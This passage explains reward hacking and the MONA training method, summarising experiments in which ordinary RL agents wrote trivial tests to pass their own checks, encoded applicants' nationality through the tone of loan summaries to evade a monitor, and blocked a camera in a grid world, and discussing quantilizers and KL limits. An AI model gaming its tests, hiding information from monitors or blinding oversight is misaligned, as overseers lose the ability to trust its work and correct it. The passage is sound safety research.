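Many of the tricks in earlier sections need two steps. The robot puts up a "wet paint" sign before mending the bench, tilts a shelf before moving the vase to it, or bolts a gate to avoid later penalties. The first step earns no reward by itself, and training reinforces it only because of what comes later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this connection. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. MONA trains each action on

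immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer considers sensible in advance. The overseer can withhold approval from putting a wet-paint sign on a broken bench simply because it doesn't look useful, without recognising the trick.

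Lengthening a penalty's time window does almost the opposite, because it adds distant harm to the score and leaves the agent free to plan around the penalty. MONA removes distant outcomes, good and bad, from the score and relies on the overseer to foresee them. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of slow harm. If a herbicide clears the drive at once and the overseer doesn't know that it will later kill the hedge, MONA trains the agent to use it.

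Farquhar and colleagues tested three environments. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in tasks with two steps.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program that had to pass them. The researchers had told it to behave like a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement during training. A rater scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. MONA's agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on hidden tests of real quality.

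In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. MONA's agent scored about that much, while the ordinary agent scored more by describing the same finances in a gloomier tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The ordinary agent's penalty from a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1.

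This is a small working example of an effect that escapes a penalty through something the penalty doesn't measure. It isn't evidence that the penalty caused the concealment, because the agent behaved similarly when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign.

The last environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The designer wanted one box in the hole, but an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. The researchers varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised from 1 to 50, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. When approval was very inaccurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. An agent that initially blocked the camera every time also stopped doing so after training with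 MONA.

Approval must not depend on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the loan agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries. Using a prediction market for approval could fail in a similar way, because traders might spot the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the approval.

MONA also can't prevent exploits that take one step. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designer has to make each step small enough to judge, which gets harder as the agent gets more capable. Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring was enough for those systems.

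### Restricting plans and penalising impact

A penalty and a restriction can work together because they fail on different actions. Suppose human engineers choose the road through the village 60% of the time, the safe road 40%, and the drained cutting once in a million designs. With λ at 1, the cutting scores 8 but is worth −4 to the designer. The safe road scores 5 and the village road 2, which match their values to the designer.

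| Agent | Plan | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | village road 60%, safe road 40% | 3.2 |
| Full search, no penalty | village road | 2 |
| Full search with penalty | drained cutting | −4 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.01), no penalty | village road | 2 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.01) with penalty | safe road 99.99%, drained cutting 0.01% | 5.0 |

The penalty steers the quantilizer away from tracked damage that humans often do, and the restriction keeps it from untracked damage that they rarely do. Neither prevents damage that is both common and untracked. If one human design in a thousand drained the hill, the quantilizer would drain it 10% of the time, and if one in a hundred did, the quantilizer would drain it every time.

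Restricting the agent also limits what it can achieve. A full search with a good penalty could find an excellent safe route that no human would think of, while a quantilizer couldn't. MONA lies in between. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals an expert's expected future reward, MONA does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward, because it improves on each of the expert's choices by one step. But they doubt that it would find anything like the move that surprised Go experts in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, since no overseer would have approved it beforehand. This limit seems to matter little when designing a road, where a competent human design is usually good enough, but a lot for a research problem that humans can't solve.

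In new situations, the advantage partly reverses. A penalty based on changes to the water table works even in terrain where no engineer has built, provided the agent predicts how its pumps will affect it. An agent that imitates people has to guess what they would do there, and its guesses may allow actions they would never take. The obvious remedy is to ask for help, but that requires a human who knows more about the new terrain than the agent does.

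Training an imitator with reinforcement learning can also gradually weaken the protection. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a policy's distance from its starting point isn't directly connected to how dangerous or surprising its actions are, and that the right penalty weight is hard to choose if overseers can't detect the exploits. With a KL budget of 5 nats, one round of training can raise an action's probability from one in a million to about 41%. If the developers then use the trained agent as the reference for another round, that round can make the action certain using less than 1 nat. The stepwise baseline has the same weakness. Keeping the original imitator as the reference for every round holds the limit at 41%, but that is still far too high for a serious harm, so the budget would also have to be much smaller.
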